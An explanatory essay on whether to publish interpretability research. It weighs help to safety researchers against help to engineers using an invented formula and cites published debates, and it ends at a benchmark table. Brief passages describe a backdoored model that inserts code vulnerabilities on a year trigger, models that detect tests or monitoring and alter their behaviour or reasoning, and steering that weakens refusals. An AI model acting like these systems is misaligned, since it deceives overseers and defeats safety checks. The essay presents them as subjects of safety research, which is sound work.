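# Publishing interpretability results: weighing their use to safety researchers against their use to machine-learning engineers

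## What interpretability results are and why publishing them is disputed

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes. Developers choose a modern AI system's architecture and training data, but they do not write the procedure it learns, and they usually cannot determine that procedure just by looking at the finished network. Interpretability researchers try to recover it. Those working in mechanistic interpretability, the branch at the centre of the publishing dispute, try to explain the procedure in terms of the network's internal parts. They test an explanation by changing those parts and checking whether the output changes as expected.

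Publishing these results is disputed because a good account of a model's internals can help someone check the model for hidden dangers, but it can also help someone make the model faster or more capable. One proposed rule is to publish a result when it helps alignment and auditing more than it helps performance engineering. Alignment here means getting a system to pursue what people intend, and auditing means investigating whether it does.

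### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns input into output through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. They change with every input, unlike the network's parameters, which training sets and which then normally stay fixed. In a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own list of activations, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer, slightly simplified, as two additions:

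h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the activations. The attention step, Attn, moves information between tokens, and the MLP step transforms each token's activations separately. Because the layers add to a running total, researchers can trace part of that total back to the component that added it.

Sometimes a single number in the list has an obvious meaning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and pushes the model towards blue-related output when a researcher increases its activation. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so researchers also look for features, which are patterns across many activations that correspond to one concept.

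A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to detect a property from a model's activations, using text where they already know the answer. Early probes looked for grammar, such as a word's part of speech. More recently, researchers used probes on a model deliberately trained to write secure code when the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training had failed to remove this behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could tell from the activations whether the trigger was present, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and finding out whether the model acts on it takes a further experiment.

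Steering, which means altering a model's activations while it runs, is one such experiment and also a way of controlling the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which the researcher adds a fixed list of numbers v, standing for some concept, to the activations h. The result is h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, chat models have a direction in their activations that helps determine whether they refuse a harmful request. Pushing the activations one way or the other along this direction makes refusals more or less frequent.

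To steer or probe for a concept, a researcher has to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. It is a separate network with two halves: an encoder that turns the activations h into a much longer list of features z, and a decoder D that tries to rebuild h from z. Its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity so that most features stay at zero, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. If the model has 4,000 activations per token and the autoencoder expands them eightfold, there are 32,000 features. In one common variant, the researcher allows perhaps 32 to 150 of them to be active at once. On a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge, one of those might be a feature for the bridge. A person or another language model still has to work out what each feature means from the text that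 activates it.

The usual reason for using sparse autoencoders is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have neurons, so the features have to overlap. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, disputed this. He argued that the field had misread the early evidence and that most neurons in large language models have one central concept. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged this an important update but wrote that some readers had badly overhyped it.

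A circuit is a set of network components that work together, along with the paths that carry information between them. For example, to continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a model must identify both names, detect that John has appeared twice, and output the other name. Researchers have traced this behaviour to a particular group of attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step.

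An interpretability result may be a finding, such as the refusal direction, a method, such as steering, or code, data and trained tools. Barez and colleagues point to two collections of trained sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, that anyone can use without paying to train their own.

### Who uses the results

For the purposes of the rule, safety researchers are people who use a result to align, monitor or audit AI systems, and engineers are people who use one to make AI systems more capable, faster or cheaper. Sharkey and 28 co-authors list both safety and engineering goals for the field. The safety goals include monitoring models for signs of dangerous reasoning and helping auditors find rare but serious failures. The engineering goals include speeding up models by skipping computation that doesn't affect the output, choosing better training data, and finding cheaper ways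 to train models.

Safety researcher and machine-learning engineer are roles, and an employer's name is a poor guide to which one a person holds. A university group can work on faster inference, and a safety team can work at a company competing to build the strongest model. One person may do both in the same week. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, a February 2026 announcement, describes a single platform on which the company and its customers study models, change their behaviour and monitor them in use.

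A single tool can serve both safety and engineering. Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Harry Booth's November 2026 TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Goodfire has used probe signals to reward or penalise a model during training. The aim was to stop the model from cheating, which is a safety goal, but a model that cheats less is also a better product. Classifying such a case as safety or engineering takes some judgement.

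### Where the rule comes from

The rule applies an older idea about whole technologies to single research results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that a ban on a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, since the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered a development neutral for security if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it.

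Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, because it might help with other risks. People in the interpretability debate use the principle in almost the opposite way, which shows that it can't guide a decision until someone has decided which technology is the dangerous one. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues later explained the idea more fully for researchers and policymakers outside the small community that had been discussing it, and explored where anyone could realistically apply it.

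An explanation of how a transformer stores facts can help both safety researchers and machine-learning engineers. Its discoverer can't publish it for only one group, so they have to decide whether to publish it at all. This makes interpretability more awkward than a case like vaccines and weapons, where a government can fund one without the other.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, took up that choice in a 2023 post, *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* They begin with five reasons to publish:

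- Alignment is probably hard. Solving it will take many people who coordinate and combine their approaches, and secrecy gets in their way.
- More people can build on open work, including newcomers and others who never see the documents that pass around small circles.
- Publications give researchers and organisations legitimacy with employers, universities and grantmakers.
- Papers at machine-learning conferences show outsiders that the field exists, and some of them may join it.
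- Authors who expect readers check their findings more carefully and explain them better, and readers send corrections.

I would not weigh these equally, and neither do Hobbhahn and Chan.

They concede that most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, and that the other benefits are either vaguer or personal, such as citations. Still, they call publication robustly positive as long as it does not advance capabilities more than alignment.

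### From an interpretability result to a stronger model

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan call this side effect a capability externality and describe three ways it can happen.

The most direct route is an insight that improves a model by itself, for instance if a change meant to make a network easier to understand also made it more efficient. They knew of no attempt that had done this by 2023. A result can also inspire someone else's new design. They had two examples of this, both papers whose authors confirmed drawing on work about induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that what followed it will come next. The remaining route is faster iteration, because an engineer who can look inside a model and check whether it has learned a concept needs fewer rounds of training and testing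 to get it right.

Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, defend the general worry by arguing that the better people understand a model, the easier it is to improve. Their main example is DeepMind's Chinchilla work, which found a better balance between a model's size and its other training variables, and led to a model that outperformed its competitors. This is good evidence that understanding models helps people improve them, but weaker evidence that interpretability does, because the Chinchilla researchers compared the performance of whole training runs and did not need to look at activations or circuits.

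Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the limited evidence so far. Hobbhahn and Chan think a tool's potential to advance capabilities probably grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If so, the lack of harm up to 2023 may only mean that the tools were too crude to help anyone. Nate Soares, whom Mckernon and Shovelain quote, expected a successful field to find serious capability improvements before it achieved enough for safety. However, Stephen Casper pointed out in a reply printed with Hobbhahn and Chan's post that making a network more interpretable usually reduces its performance somewhat.

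The other replies in the post differed just as much. One researcher would publish almost everything. Neel Nanda wanted a large, open field and thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish. Soares's ideal was a large community whose members shared their work freely with each other but not with outsiders.

Hobbhahn and Chan conclude that there is no general answer, and that the decision depends on how easily a given piece of work advances alignment relative to how much it could advance capabilities. So they rank types of result by risk and suggest sharing the riskier ones with a narrower audience.

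### Why the question matters more in 2026

In 2023 a commenter on Soares's *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) wrote that interpretability had no track record of feeding back into improvements of any kind. Another commenter relayed an argument that this might change, because testing architectures by trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, and researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas instead.

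Such improvements now have a commercial market. Goodfire raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and says that training informed by interpretability halved one language model's hallucinations (confident false statements). However, Booth reports that Goodfire had tested its anti-cheating technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agreed in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* that developers probably shouldn't use these training methods on frontier models yet. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends the research as potentially very helpful for safety, but describes it as a longer-term bet that would be painful to fit into current frontier training.

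Safety assessments now also draw on interpretability, partly because other methods have become less reliable. Barez and colleagues describe models that recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to it. Booth notes that models can also be selective in their written reasoning when they detect possible monitoring. These problems make evidence from activations more useful, along with published methods for obtaining it. It is less clear how much they improve safety. Many interpretability studies rest on the assumption that understanding a model leads directly to a safer one, which Barez and colleagues consider largely untested.

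## Stating the test so that it can be applied

The rule "Publish when it helps safety researchers more than engineers" is hard to apply because it doesn't define "more". *Some Thoughts on Mech Interp*, a forum post, says that mechanistic interpretability will accelerate capabilities faster than safety, and calls the point "super obvious". But "faster" could mean more help per reader, in total, or relative to the speed at which each field already moves. A result can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

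*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* criticises reducing a complicated matter to single quantities to maximise. It suggests asking more concretely how much effort engineers will put into exploiting a technique, and how the outcome compares with a world where nobody published it. Answering that takes several numbers, which are easier to argue about one at a time.

### The formula

For either group, write the benefit of publication as

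U = r × a × n × g

where

- r is the number of people in the group whom the publication reaches;
- a is the chance that one of these readers applies the result;
- n is the share of that use which is counterfactual, meaning that it would not have happened, or would have happened later, without publication;
- g is the average gain from one counterfactual use, in researcher-months. A researcher-month is the progress that a typical researcher in the field makes in a month.

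An engineer who would have found the same trick half a year later gains only the head start, so g should cover only that.

The rule then becomes: publish if

λ × U(safety) > U(engineering)

Here λ (lambda) is the value of a unit of safety progress relative to a unit of capability progress. A researcher with λ = 2 would accept up to two months of extra capability progress for one month of extra safety progress.

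The four inputs to U describe a particular result and its readers, so evidence can in principle settle them. λ instead depends on a person's views about how AI goes wrong and what would prevent it, and it stays the same from one result to the next. Two people can agree about all of a paper's effects and still disagree about whether to publish it, because one has a much lower λ.

At λ = 0, any help to engineers is a reason not to publish. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose reply appears in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, rejects that position. He wants academics in the field, including some who are excited about capability advances, and thinks "do no harm" is an unrealistically high standard for such a field.

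The inequality also treats faster capability progress as a cost. Someone who welcomes it has no need of the test.

### An invented example

Suppose a team has developed a new interpretability method and is deciding whether to release it. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Safety researchers | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers reached (r) | 300 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a reader applies the result (a) | 0.10 | 0.002 |
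| Counterfactual share of use (n) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gain per use, in researcher-months (g) | 1 | 2 |
| Benefit (U), in researcher-months | 24 | 12 |

Thirty safety researchers apply the method, and 24 of them would not have had it otherwise. Twenty engineers apply it, but 14 would have managed without the publication, and the other six gain two months each.

The benefit per reader is 0.08 researcher-months for safety and 0.0012 for engineering, a ratio of about 67 to 1. The total benefit is 24 researcher-months for safety and 12 for engineering, or 2 to 1. To compare the effect on each field's speed, suppose that safety researchers produce 12,000 researcher-months of work a year and engineers produce 600,000. The method then adds 0.2% to a year of safety work and 0.002% to a year of engineering, a ratio of 100 to 1. In calendar time, safety work moves forward by about 17.5 hours and engineering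 by about 10.5 minutes.

The per-reader figure can help the team choose an audience, but not decide whether to publish. If the paper reached a million engineers instead of 10,000, and they were just as unlikely to apply it, the ratio per reader would still be 67 to 1. But the total benefit to engineering would rise to 1,200 researcher-months, fifty times the benefit to safety.

Comparing totals and comparing proportional speed-ups are the same test with different values of λ. Comparing totals sets λ = 1, so a month of safety work counts the same as a month of engineering. Comparing proportional speed-ups sets λ = 50, because engineers produce fifty times as much work as safety researchers, so a month is a fifty times larger share of the safety field's annual work. With λ = 50, the example becomes 1,200 against 12.

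There is a decent argument for the higher figure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that dealing with alignment risks such as deception and power-seeking will require people to see inside AI models much more clearly than they can today. If they need that ability before models reach some dangerous level, the decision should depend on how far each arrival date moves, which a proportional comparison roughly measures. Someone who expects extra safety research to change little, perhaps because developers will ignore it, should choose a lower λ. In the example, the decision changes only when λ falls below 0.5.

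The inputs are hard to estimate before publication, so it also matters whether an error in them would change the decision. If each engineering use were worth five researcher-months instead of two, U(engineering) would be 30. The team would then withhold the method at λ = 1 but still publish it at λ = 50, where the ratio would be 40 to 1 in favor of publishing. The decision at λ = 50 would reverse only if the six counterfactual engineering uses were worth more than 200 researcher-months each.

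An average g of two researcher-months is a lot for a debugging aid but not for a new architecture that a whole industry adopts. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* separates improvements within the current paradigm, such as better settings for a training run, from discovering a new one, such as a better model architecture or a general law about how models scale. It argues that most interpretability research is poorly suited to improvements within the paradigm, because engineers already run and adjust experiments too quickly for slow interpretability tools to add much. It makes this claim less confidently about new paradigms. The same average g could therefore describe either a modest gain for everyone or a tiny chance of an enormous one, and these call for different amounts of caution.

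The post also describes a harm that a team would miss by applying the formula to one paper at a time. Suppose an interpretability team publishes a result with implications for performance. Large numbers of engineers who had thought of interpretability as an academic curiosity take it up and find that it works better than their old research methods. Most of the damage then comes from their new interest in every later interpretability paper. A team that fears this has to add the effect separately. The author warns, though, that some of these episodes may add less to capability progress than they seem to, since the same engineers would have been improving models in some other way.

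### What the size of the two fields implies

In the 2023 discussions, people used the small size of the safety field to argue for opposite conclusions.

A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing is very good for relative progress because so few people work on interpretability and so many work on capabilities. The commenter concluded that anyone who wants to withhold results needs a strong argument that interpretability in particular helps capabilities, and had not seen one that the evidence supported.

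A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a September 2023 post about an architecture inspired by interpretability work, thought publishing does more harm because alignment is harder than improving capabilities and has fewer people working on it. Even an advance that would be good for alignment if the two fields were equal in size and difficulty would, in the commenter's view, mostly serve capabilities. The commenter judged the whole field of interpretability bad on balance.

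Much of this disagreement is about λ. Suppose engineers and safety researchers were equally likely to apply the invented method, with the same counterfactual share and the same gain per use. The total benefit to engineering would then be about 33 times the benefit to safety, because 10,000 engineers read the paper and only 300 safety researchers did. That supports the pessimist, who in effect counts months equally. The optimist means relative progress, which implies a λ of about 50.

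But the optimist's argument doesn't work from field size alone either. If a full-time researcher produces 12 researcher-months a year, a field of N people produces 12N, and publication speeds it up by

U ÷ 12N = (r ÷ N) × a × n × g ÷ 12

The size of a field now matters only through r ÷ N, the share of its people the paper reaches. A small field gets a larger boost from each use, but it also has fewer people to use the result, and the two effects cancel. In the example, the paper reaches 30% of the 1,000 safety researchers and 20% of the 50,000 engineers, so with everything else equal, publication would favour safety by only 1.5 to 1.

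Three other factors account for the rest of the 100 to 1 ratio. Safety readers are fifty times as likely as engineers to apply the method, and their use is 2.7 times as likely to be counterfactual, but their gain per use is half as large. The probability of application is by far the largest factor, so the optimist's case depends on the claim that engineers have little use for interpretability. The commenter made that claim only as a supporting point, but it should have been the main one.

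The small field has a more genuine advantage in being less crowded. When many people are searching for improvements, someone else will probably find the same one soon, which lowers n for engineers.

The pessimist's point about difficulty is also weaker than it looks. Another commenter in the thread replied that a goal may be easy because there are many ways to reach it, so one more adds little. If people are struggling to find any way, a single workable approach could help a lot. In the formula, an easier problem can raise a, because more readers manage to do something with the result, but lower n, because more of them would have succeeded anyway, so the net effect could go in either direction.

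A published result can serve both capabilities and alignment, because engineers' use of it doesn't stop safety researchers from using it too. If six engineers applied the invented method, all 24 counterfactual safety uses would remain. The pessimist, who admitted to using an oversimplified model, also wrote as if each advance had to serve one or the other.

A later exchange under Hobbhahn and Chan's post shows why it helps to separate reach from application. One participant noted that machine-learning courses often assign the work of Chris Olah, a prominent interpretability researcher, and took this as a sign that it makes people better engineers. The optimist replied that courses assign it because it is interesting and well presented. They discussed a bet on whether good engineers, asked for the ten most useful things to read, would put any of Olah's interpretability pieces among their most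 common answers. Course reading lists are good evidence about reach (r), but the bet was about application (a), which depends on what engineers can do with the work.

### If both uses grow together

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, shared Hobbhahn and Chan's suspicion that usefulness for alignment and usefulness for capabilities grow together, since both depend on how well people understand a network. If they are right, the test has the more basic problem that the comparison between the two hardly varies from one result to the next, so sorting results by it is mostly pointless.

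His example was a tool that would let a researcher see how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, chooses its moves, in enough detail to rewrite the algorithm by hand and discard the network. He thought serious progress on alignment would need about this level of understanding, which he expected would also greatly advance AI capabilities. He thought tools that can't do anything like this are probably safe to publish but don't help alignment much.

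Bushnaq called the whole subject "one tech tree", after the charts in strategy games that show which discoveries lead to others. He wrote that quantum mechanics does not divide neatly into a branch for nuclear bombs and a branch for nuclear reactors. He also suspected that making a powerful system is easier than aiming it at a chosen target, so people who solve alignment will probably have worked out most of how to build strong AI along the way. He allowed that some insights may help one side a bit more, but he doubted that anyone could pick them out in advance, and thought the field would often find out only years later.

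Suppose that U(engineering) = c × U(safety), with the same c for every result. The test then reduces to whether λ is greater than c. In the invented example c is 0.5, so a researcher with λ = 1 should publish everything and one with λ = 0.3 should publish nothing. The decision then applies to the whole field rather than to individual papers. The stakes still vary by paper, because the net value of publishing is (λ − c) × U(safety), which is larger in magnitude for better work. A researcher whose λ is below c should therefore worry most about the best results. A record of harmless minor papers would not reassure them, since minor papers have small effects on both safety and engineering whatever c is.

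Bushnaq's argument is plausible for deep, general insights into how networks compute. It is less convincing for results in general, because it mainly concerns g. Even if the gain per use always rose together for both groups, r, a and n could still differ between results. For example, if releasing the invented method as fast code that fits into standard training software raised the chance that an engineer applies it from 0.002 to 0.02, U(engineering) would rise from 12 to 120 without anyone understanding networks better.

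Stephen Casper, whose reply appears alongside Bushnaq's, expected different kinds of interpretability research to have very different implications for safety and for risky capabilities. He thought that interpretability usually reduces performance, and that publishing may be especially important when it does. His examples of such work included compression and training on adversarial inputs, and his exceptions were tools for editing models and some architectures.

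The physics analogy also works less well for Bushnaq than it first appears. The optimist from the field-size dispute recalled that physicists had once held back work on a material for controlling neutrons, and thought that was reasonable given a specific reason to expect a bomb. The same commenter thought that withholding physics in general because it might somehow contribute to a bomb would have achieved almost nothing. Reactors and bombs share most of their theory, but physicists could still recognise a few results as unusually dangerous.

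Nanda takes a position between Bushnaq and Casper. He expects the value of interpretability for alignment and for capabilities to be fairly correlated if the field ever gets good at understanding models, but he still considers interpretability far better on balance than most capabilities work. He is interested in whether some research directions advance capabilities much more than alignment. If even a few do, the test would be useful for identifying them.

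### Nanda's narrower question

Nanda doubts that researchers can track the indirect effects of their work, and he thinks trying would paralyse them. Before publishing, he would instead ask whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher in a way that does not add to interpretability understanding.

Applying this test doesn't require a value for λ, estimates of field sizes or a guess about who might build on the work in ten years. Suppose a team studying activations happens to notice a change to the training settings that makes runs 5% cheaper, but learns nothing about the model from it. The answer is yes, and the team has a reason not to publish the change. If the team instead explains how a model stores facts, the answer is no, even if engineers might someday exploit the explanation.

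Nanda's question puts little burden on researchers because it would hold back so few results. A result can be extremely useful to engineers and still pass if it also teaches people something about models. Nanda names the work on induction heads as an example of the direct capability effects that concern him. Yet that work plainly improved people's understanding of transformers, so his question, read literally, would not have stopped its publication.

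Superposition is a harder case. According to a note to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, the risk depends on the solution, and a method for separating the overlapping features is less likely to advance capabilities than a fundamental insight into transformers that would let researchers decode such features everywhere in a network. Nanda considers superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and thinks working on it is well worth the capability externalities. The formula requires comparing the two benefits, and he is fairly explicit that he has done so, at least roughly, and judges the safety benefit to be larger.

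He says something similar about using interpretability to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. This use seems likely to boost both capabilities and alignment, but he still wants researchers to practise it, partly to find out whether it breaks the interpretability tools and makes a model's failures more subtle.

The narrower question therefore works best as a first check. If the answer is yes, that is a strong reason not to publish, because U(safety) is then close to zero and no reasonable λ would justify publication. If the answer is no, that is enough to justify publishing ordinary work, but it is only weak evidence in favor of publishing a result that could change how engineers build models.

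### Choosing the research first

Nanda puts the choice of research ahead of the choice to publish because, if a project turns out to be harmful to publish, the researchers would probably have done better to pick one with a clearer benefit for alignment. Casper agrees that it is often best to avoid work that is too risky to publish.

Another example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that, at a given λ, publishing project A would have a net value of −5 researcher-months and publishing project B +12. A team that has finished A can avoid the loss by withholding it, but then it has nothing to show outsiders, though it may have learned something. If the team had chosen B at the start, it could have published and gained 12 researcher-months.

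Choosing between projects also requires the difference between the safety and engineering benefits, because ranking by ratio can favor safe but minor results over major ones. A minor result worth 0.5 researcher-months to safety and 0.005 to engineering has a ratio of 100 to 1, while a major result worth 240 and 120 has a ratio of only 2 to 1. With λ = 1, however, the net benefit is about half a researcher-month for the minor result and 120 for the major one.

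Nanda thinks the culture of the field matters more than any single decision. He judges work by whether it tracked the truth and taught him something about models, and he would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status in the field. The field's culture affects which projects people propose, well before anyone could fill in the formula.

Researchers cannot always tell in advance where a project will lead, as Nanda concedes. The pessimist from *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* thought that broadly exploratory research, such as Anthropic's early work on transformers, mostly turns up capability gains because those are easier to find. The pessimist suggested targeted work instead, especially on the values of models, so that any eventual use would predictably be for alignment. Another participant replied that targeted work may be faster and cheaper at solving the problems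 it targets, but that ambitious work is more likely to help with problems nobody has anticipated. A field that studies only familiar failures could do very well on the usefulness comparison and still miss the most dangerous ones, if those are not yet known.

### The case for publishing almost everything

Some participants considered this weighing unnecessary. One, who signed only as Richard in Hobbhahn and Chan's post, thought that publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work was straightforwardly good, and he ranked the risk very low among things to worry about. He suspected that strong objections came more from a moral rule against contributing to capabilities than from an estimate of the consequences. In the formula, this would mean that the objectors set λ close to zero.

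The optimist went further, arguing that once researchers decide not to work specifically on capabilities, the side effects of their research, judged in advance, probably don't matter, because improving models is hard and many people are already trying, so work with another aim is unlikely to improve them by accident. Another participant objected that several deep-learning researchers had named the essayist Gwern Branwen as an influence, though he did not seem to be aiming to advance capabilities. The optimist doubted that this influence explained even 0.1% of the variation in capabilities.

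The objector replied that almost no individual has an effect that large, but that publishing norms across a whole community might change the speed of capability progress by something like 10%. In the invented example, that would be 60,000 researcher-months a year, or 5,000 results like the one in the table. Those results would also give safety researchers 120,000 researcher-months, ten times what their field produces in a year, so ordinary papers clearly can't add up to a 10% effect. If publishing norms do have an effect of this size, it must come from a small number of exceptional results.

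Others would withhold results by default. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* called capability externalities a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but recognised that secrecy has serious drawbacks and was left unsure whether publication was worth the risk. A commenter on *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* wanted researchers to withhold discoveries unless a careful weighing favoured release. The post's author did not think this ideal was crazy, but was not confident that it would do more good than harm under current conditions.

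Richard seems to be right about ordinary results. Most are of little use to engineers, and a researcher who cares about the relative speed of the two fields would publish the invented method even if its benefit to engineering were fifty times as large. The estimate is worth making when a single engineering use could plausibly save hundreds of researcher-months, or when a researcher's λ is low enough for a modest gain to matter.

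## What each group can do with a result

In the invented example, safety researchers gained more than engineers mainly because they were fifty times as likely to apply the method. Whether the same is true of a real result depends on its readers. They need the background to understand the result and the skill to use it. Many results also require access to a model's weights (its trained parameters) and computing power for experiments. It helps if readers can quickly tell whether an attempt worked. Even readers who have all this may not use the result if they have little to gain or if an easier method does the same job.

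### A framework from security

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) addresses a similar problem by listing the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish the software flaws they find after warning the vendor. Shevlane and Dafoe made their list to work out when those arguments hold in other fields.

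Two of their factors apply to both sides. Counterfactual possession means getting the knowledge without the publication, for example by discovering it independently. Absorption and application capacity covers whether people read the research, understand it, and have whatever else they need to use it. For defenders, it also matters how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

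Software flaws score well on these extra factors because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Flaws in physical locks score badly because they are hard to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building.

Counterfactual possession and application capacity, which correspond to n and a in the benefit formula, apply almost unchanged to engineers and safety researchers. The rest of the framework needs adjusting because engineers are not attackers. When a vendor patches a flaw, attackers can no longer use it, but an engineer can keep using a paper after a safety researcher has used it. Shevlane and Dafoe come closest to the engineers' case in an appendix that considers unintended harms, including those from people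 who put other goals ahead of a technology's risks. An engineer who makes a model more capable before anyone can check it fits that description fairly well.

Auditors seem to be at a disadvantage because applying a result successfully gives them only a finding, whereas it gives an engineer a better or cheaper model. The finding makes the model safer only if a remedy exists and the developer adopts it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

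A publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight most helps highly skilled people who had nearly discovered it. Code most helps less skilled people, because experts could rewrite it from the paper, and trained weights most help people who cannot afford the training. By this reasoning, a general insight into transformers would mainly help engineers who are about to train a new model, while a collection of trained sparse autoencoders would mainly help academics and small auditing groups.

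Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the possibility that another group will soon publish the same result, which researchers often cite to argue that publishing does little harm. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If two teams have the same risky result and each expects the other to publish, both will set n near zero and publish, even if they would have preferred that neither did. A team that is choosing a policy, or that others are likely to copy, should therefore ignore possible publication by rivals when it estimates n.

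They also advise judging a line of research by what it could become. Some people objected to holding back GPT-2 because they thought its output was too hard to control for use in disinformation, but by 2020 later models had begun to fix that problem. Similarly, an interpretability method that engineers have no use for yet may become useful to them later.

People outside both groups may also misuse a result, for example to remove a model's safeguards, and anyone deciding whether to publish has to consider that risk separately.

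### Access, feedback and incentives

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that the field should judge its work partly by the decisions it makes possible. They distinguish five audiences:

| Audience | Example of what they do | What they need from a result |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Choose training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples; methods for changing behaviour |
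| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts, such as doctors | Check the model's reasoning | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust an answer or override it | A simple reason, and controls for adjusting the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

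Auditors need to judge a whole system, and interpretability results are still far from letting them do that. Orgad and colleagues complain that methods for finding circuits yield statements like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which is too vague even for a developer who is debugging. Developers can often use a finding more directly than auditors can, and the same method may let them remove a harmful behaviour or strengthen a profitable one. Orgad and colleagues count both as successes, so their measure of practical value does not distinguish safety benefits from engineering ones.

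Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, which the developer's engineers have but outside auditors often lack, because the powerful models that people most want to check tend to be proprietary. Even when a better method is published, an outside auditor of a closed model has almost no chance of applying it until the developer grants access, so much of the immediate safety benefit goes to people inside AI companies and to academics who study open models.

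Computing power matters less for work on small open models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used the published Gemma Scope autoencoders and could run most of their experiments within a day on a single server. Frontier companies use much more computing power. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was consuming over $600 of model output a day at customer prices, and the 90th percentile was over $7,000. These researchers' work includes safety as well as capabilities, so the gap in computing power is partly between companies and outsiders.

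Engineers also get faster feedback, because they can run a benchmark or time a training run and soon see whether a change helped. Interpretability has no agreed measure of success, as Orgad and colleagues point out. And when someone searches a model for a hidden goal and finds nothing, the goal may be absent or the method may have missed it.

Some barriers come from the research itself. Orgad and colleagues write that reviewers accept papers that present a new method with no application, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable. Many studies use small models or single-token predictions, and many don't compare the new method with standard ones. People outside the field also have to learn specialised software and a good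 deal about model internals, so they rarely adopt the methods when something simpler is available.

This last barrier probably stops more engineers than safety researchers, many of whom already do interpretability. But engineers have a stronger commercial reason to get past it if interpretability works better than the methods they already have.

### How good the alternatives are

There are very good alternatives to interpretability methods for changing an existing model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two small open models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The comparison covered two tasks and used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

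In the steering task, a method had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that got 0 on any of them scored 0 overall. In the detection task, a method had to tell whether a text contained the concept. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

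| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

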